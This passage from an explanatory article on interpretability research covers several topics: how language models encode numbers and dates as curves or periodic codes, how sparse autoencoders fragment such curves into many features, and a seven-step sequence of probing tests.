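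They ran three further checks. First, weight vectors for nearby means were similar, and the similarity changed smoothly with distance. Second, they could estimate the weights for 350 from those for neighbouring means, without training on 350. Third, they took a probe that separates 300 from 350 and applied it to other pairs. It worked on nearby pairs but less well on more distant ones. This indicates that the activations lie on a curve, because one direction would separate every pair if they lay on a straight line.

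The last check could also identify a short period. Suppose a probe on the four circles is the vector for 45 minus the vector for 40, so that it scores 45 higher. The formulas above predict that it will also rank 55 above 50 and 95 above 90, because these pairs have the same last digits as 45 and 40. But it will wrongly rank 45 above 50, because 50 has the same last digit as 40. Only a code with short periods reverses the order at regular intervals. A straight line would give the right order every time, and a rippled curve would do so only near the original pair.

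A probe's weights describe how it reads the value, which isn't necessarily how the model stores it, as Sarfati and colleagues stress. The two differ partly because a trained probe gives less weight to directions in which the activations are noisy. Comparing the average activations for each value is therefore a useful check on any conclusion drawn from the weights.

### Sparse autoencoders can split one curve into many features

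Researchers must choose a quantity before training a probe for it, but they can train a sparse autoencoder, the most common tool for dictionary learning, without choosing one. However, each of the autoencoder's features can contribute only a positive amount, and the training penalty that keeps few features active also tends to make the autoencoder split a curve across several features.

An autoencoder can lower its penalty by covering a circle with more features. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and the penalty is the sum of the features' strengths. Reconstructing a point on the circle from four directions at right angles gives an average penalty of 1.27. The average falls to 1.05 with eight evenly spaced directions and to 1.01 with sixteen. Each extra feature responds to a smaller arc and reduces the penalty less. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*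 (2025) found that autoencoders trained on a circle could slightly reduce their loss this way, perhaps instead of learning rarer features elsewhere.

The resulting features can be hard to interpret, even in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where dictionaries of different sizes agreed on how to divide the character count. Gurnee and colleagues found three features for roughly the same range of counts, about 20 to 45. One was active at every line width, one mainly on long lines, and one mainly near the end of a line. The researchers call the extra effort of understanding so many features a "complexity tax".

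In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Ideally, a small fixed group of features would span the dimensions that a curve occupies, and all of them would be active for every value. None came close; rebuilding a curve took many more features than it has dimensions, and these features overlapped and partly duplicated one another.

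For calendar years, most of the autoencoders learned some features for the decade and others that became active every ten years, according to the last digit. This looks like a periodic code, whereas the years in GPT-2 small lay on a single rippled curve. However, the pattern may come from tokenization. Llama 3.1 splits a year such as 1987 into the tokens "198" and "7", so if the activations came from the last token, a feature that merely detects "7" would also be active every ten years.

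Researchers can try to reassemble the pieces by grouping related features. In the first version of their paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month circles by grouping features that point in similar directions or are active on the same tokens. Bhalla and colleagues object that features on different parts of a curve need not point in similar directions. In their comparison, similarity of direction failed to separate features for colours, weekdays and temperatures. Statistics on which features are active together, or tend not to be, worked much better. The comparison was small, with only three features for each quantity, and the results of Engels and colleagues show that grouping by similarity can work for some circles.

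An alternative is to use dictionaries whose basic elements are blocks of several dimensions. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (August 2026) finds that these dictionaries help but don't remove the problem. On artificial data with known shapes, they recovered helices reliably and split curves less often than ordinary sparse autoencoders did. When they did split a shape, they almost always split it across exactly two blocks.

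### A practical sequence of tests

No single probe is enough, but most of the useful tests are cheap once a researcher has the activations. For numbers, a reasonable order would be:

1. Collect activations for every value from varied, ordinary text. Set aside both scattered values and a complete run such as 40 to 49.
2. Fit a scalar probe and plot its errors against the true value. Random scatter is consistent with a line, a slow wave suggests a curve, and a pattern that repeats every ten numbers suggests a short period. R² alone can hide all of these.
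3. Fit regressions for the cosine and sine of the phase at many periods, including unlikely ones such as 7, and score them on the omitted values. A period that appears in the Fourier spectrum but not here is not linearly readable.
4. Train classifiers for the corresponding residues and repeat the training with shuffled labels, matching the numbers for token frequency.
5. Train a sinusoidal probe and inspect the frequencies it learns. Then remove the short waves and check whether its errors become small misses, and remove the long ones and check whether they become multiples of ten.
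6. Compare the average activations of all pairs of values. One broad peak in similarity around each value suggests a unimodal code, and further peaks at every tenth value suggest a periodic one.
7. Rotate the activation on one circle, leave the others alone, and check whether the model's output changes as the code predicts.

The first six tests examine only what the activations contain. If they find the same periods, the seventh can test whether the model uses those periods, and the earlier results determine which directions to rotate and by how much.
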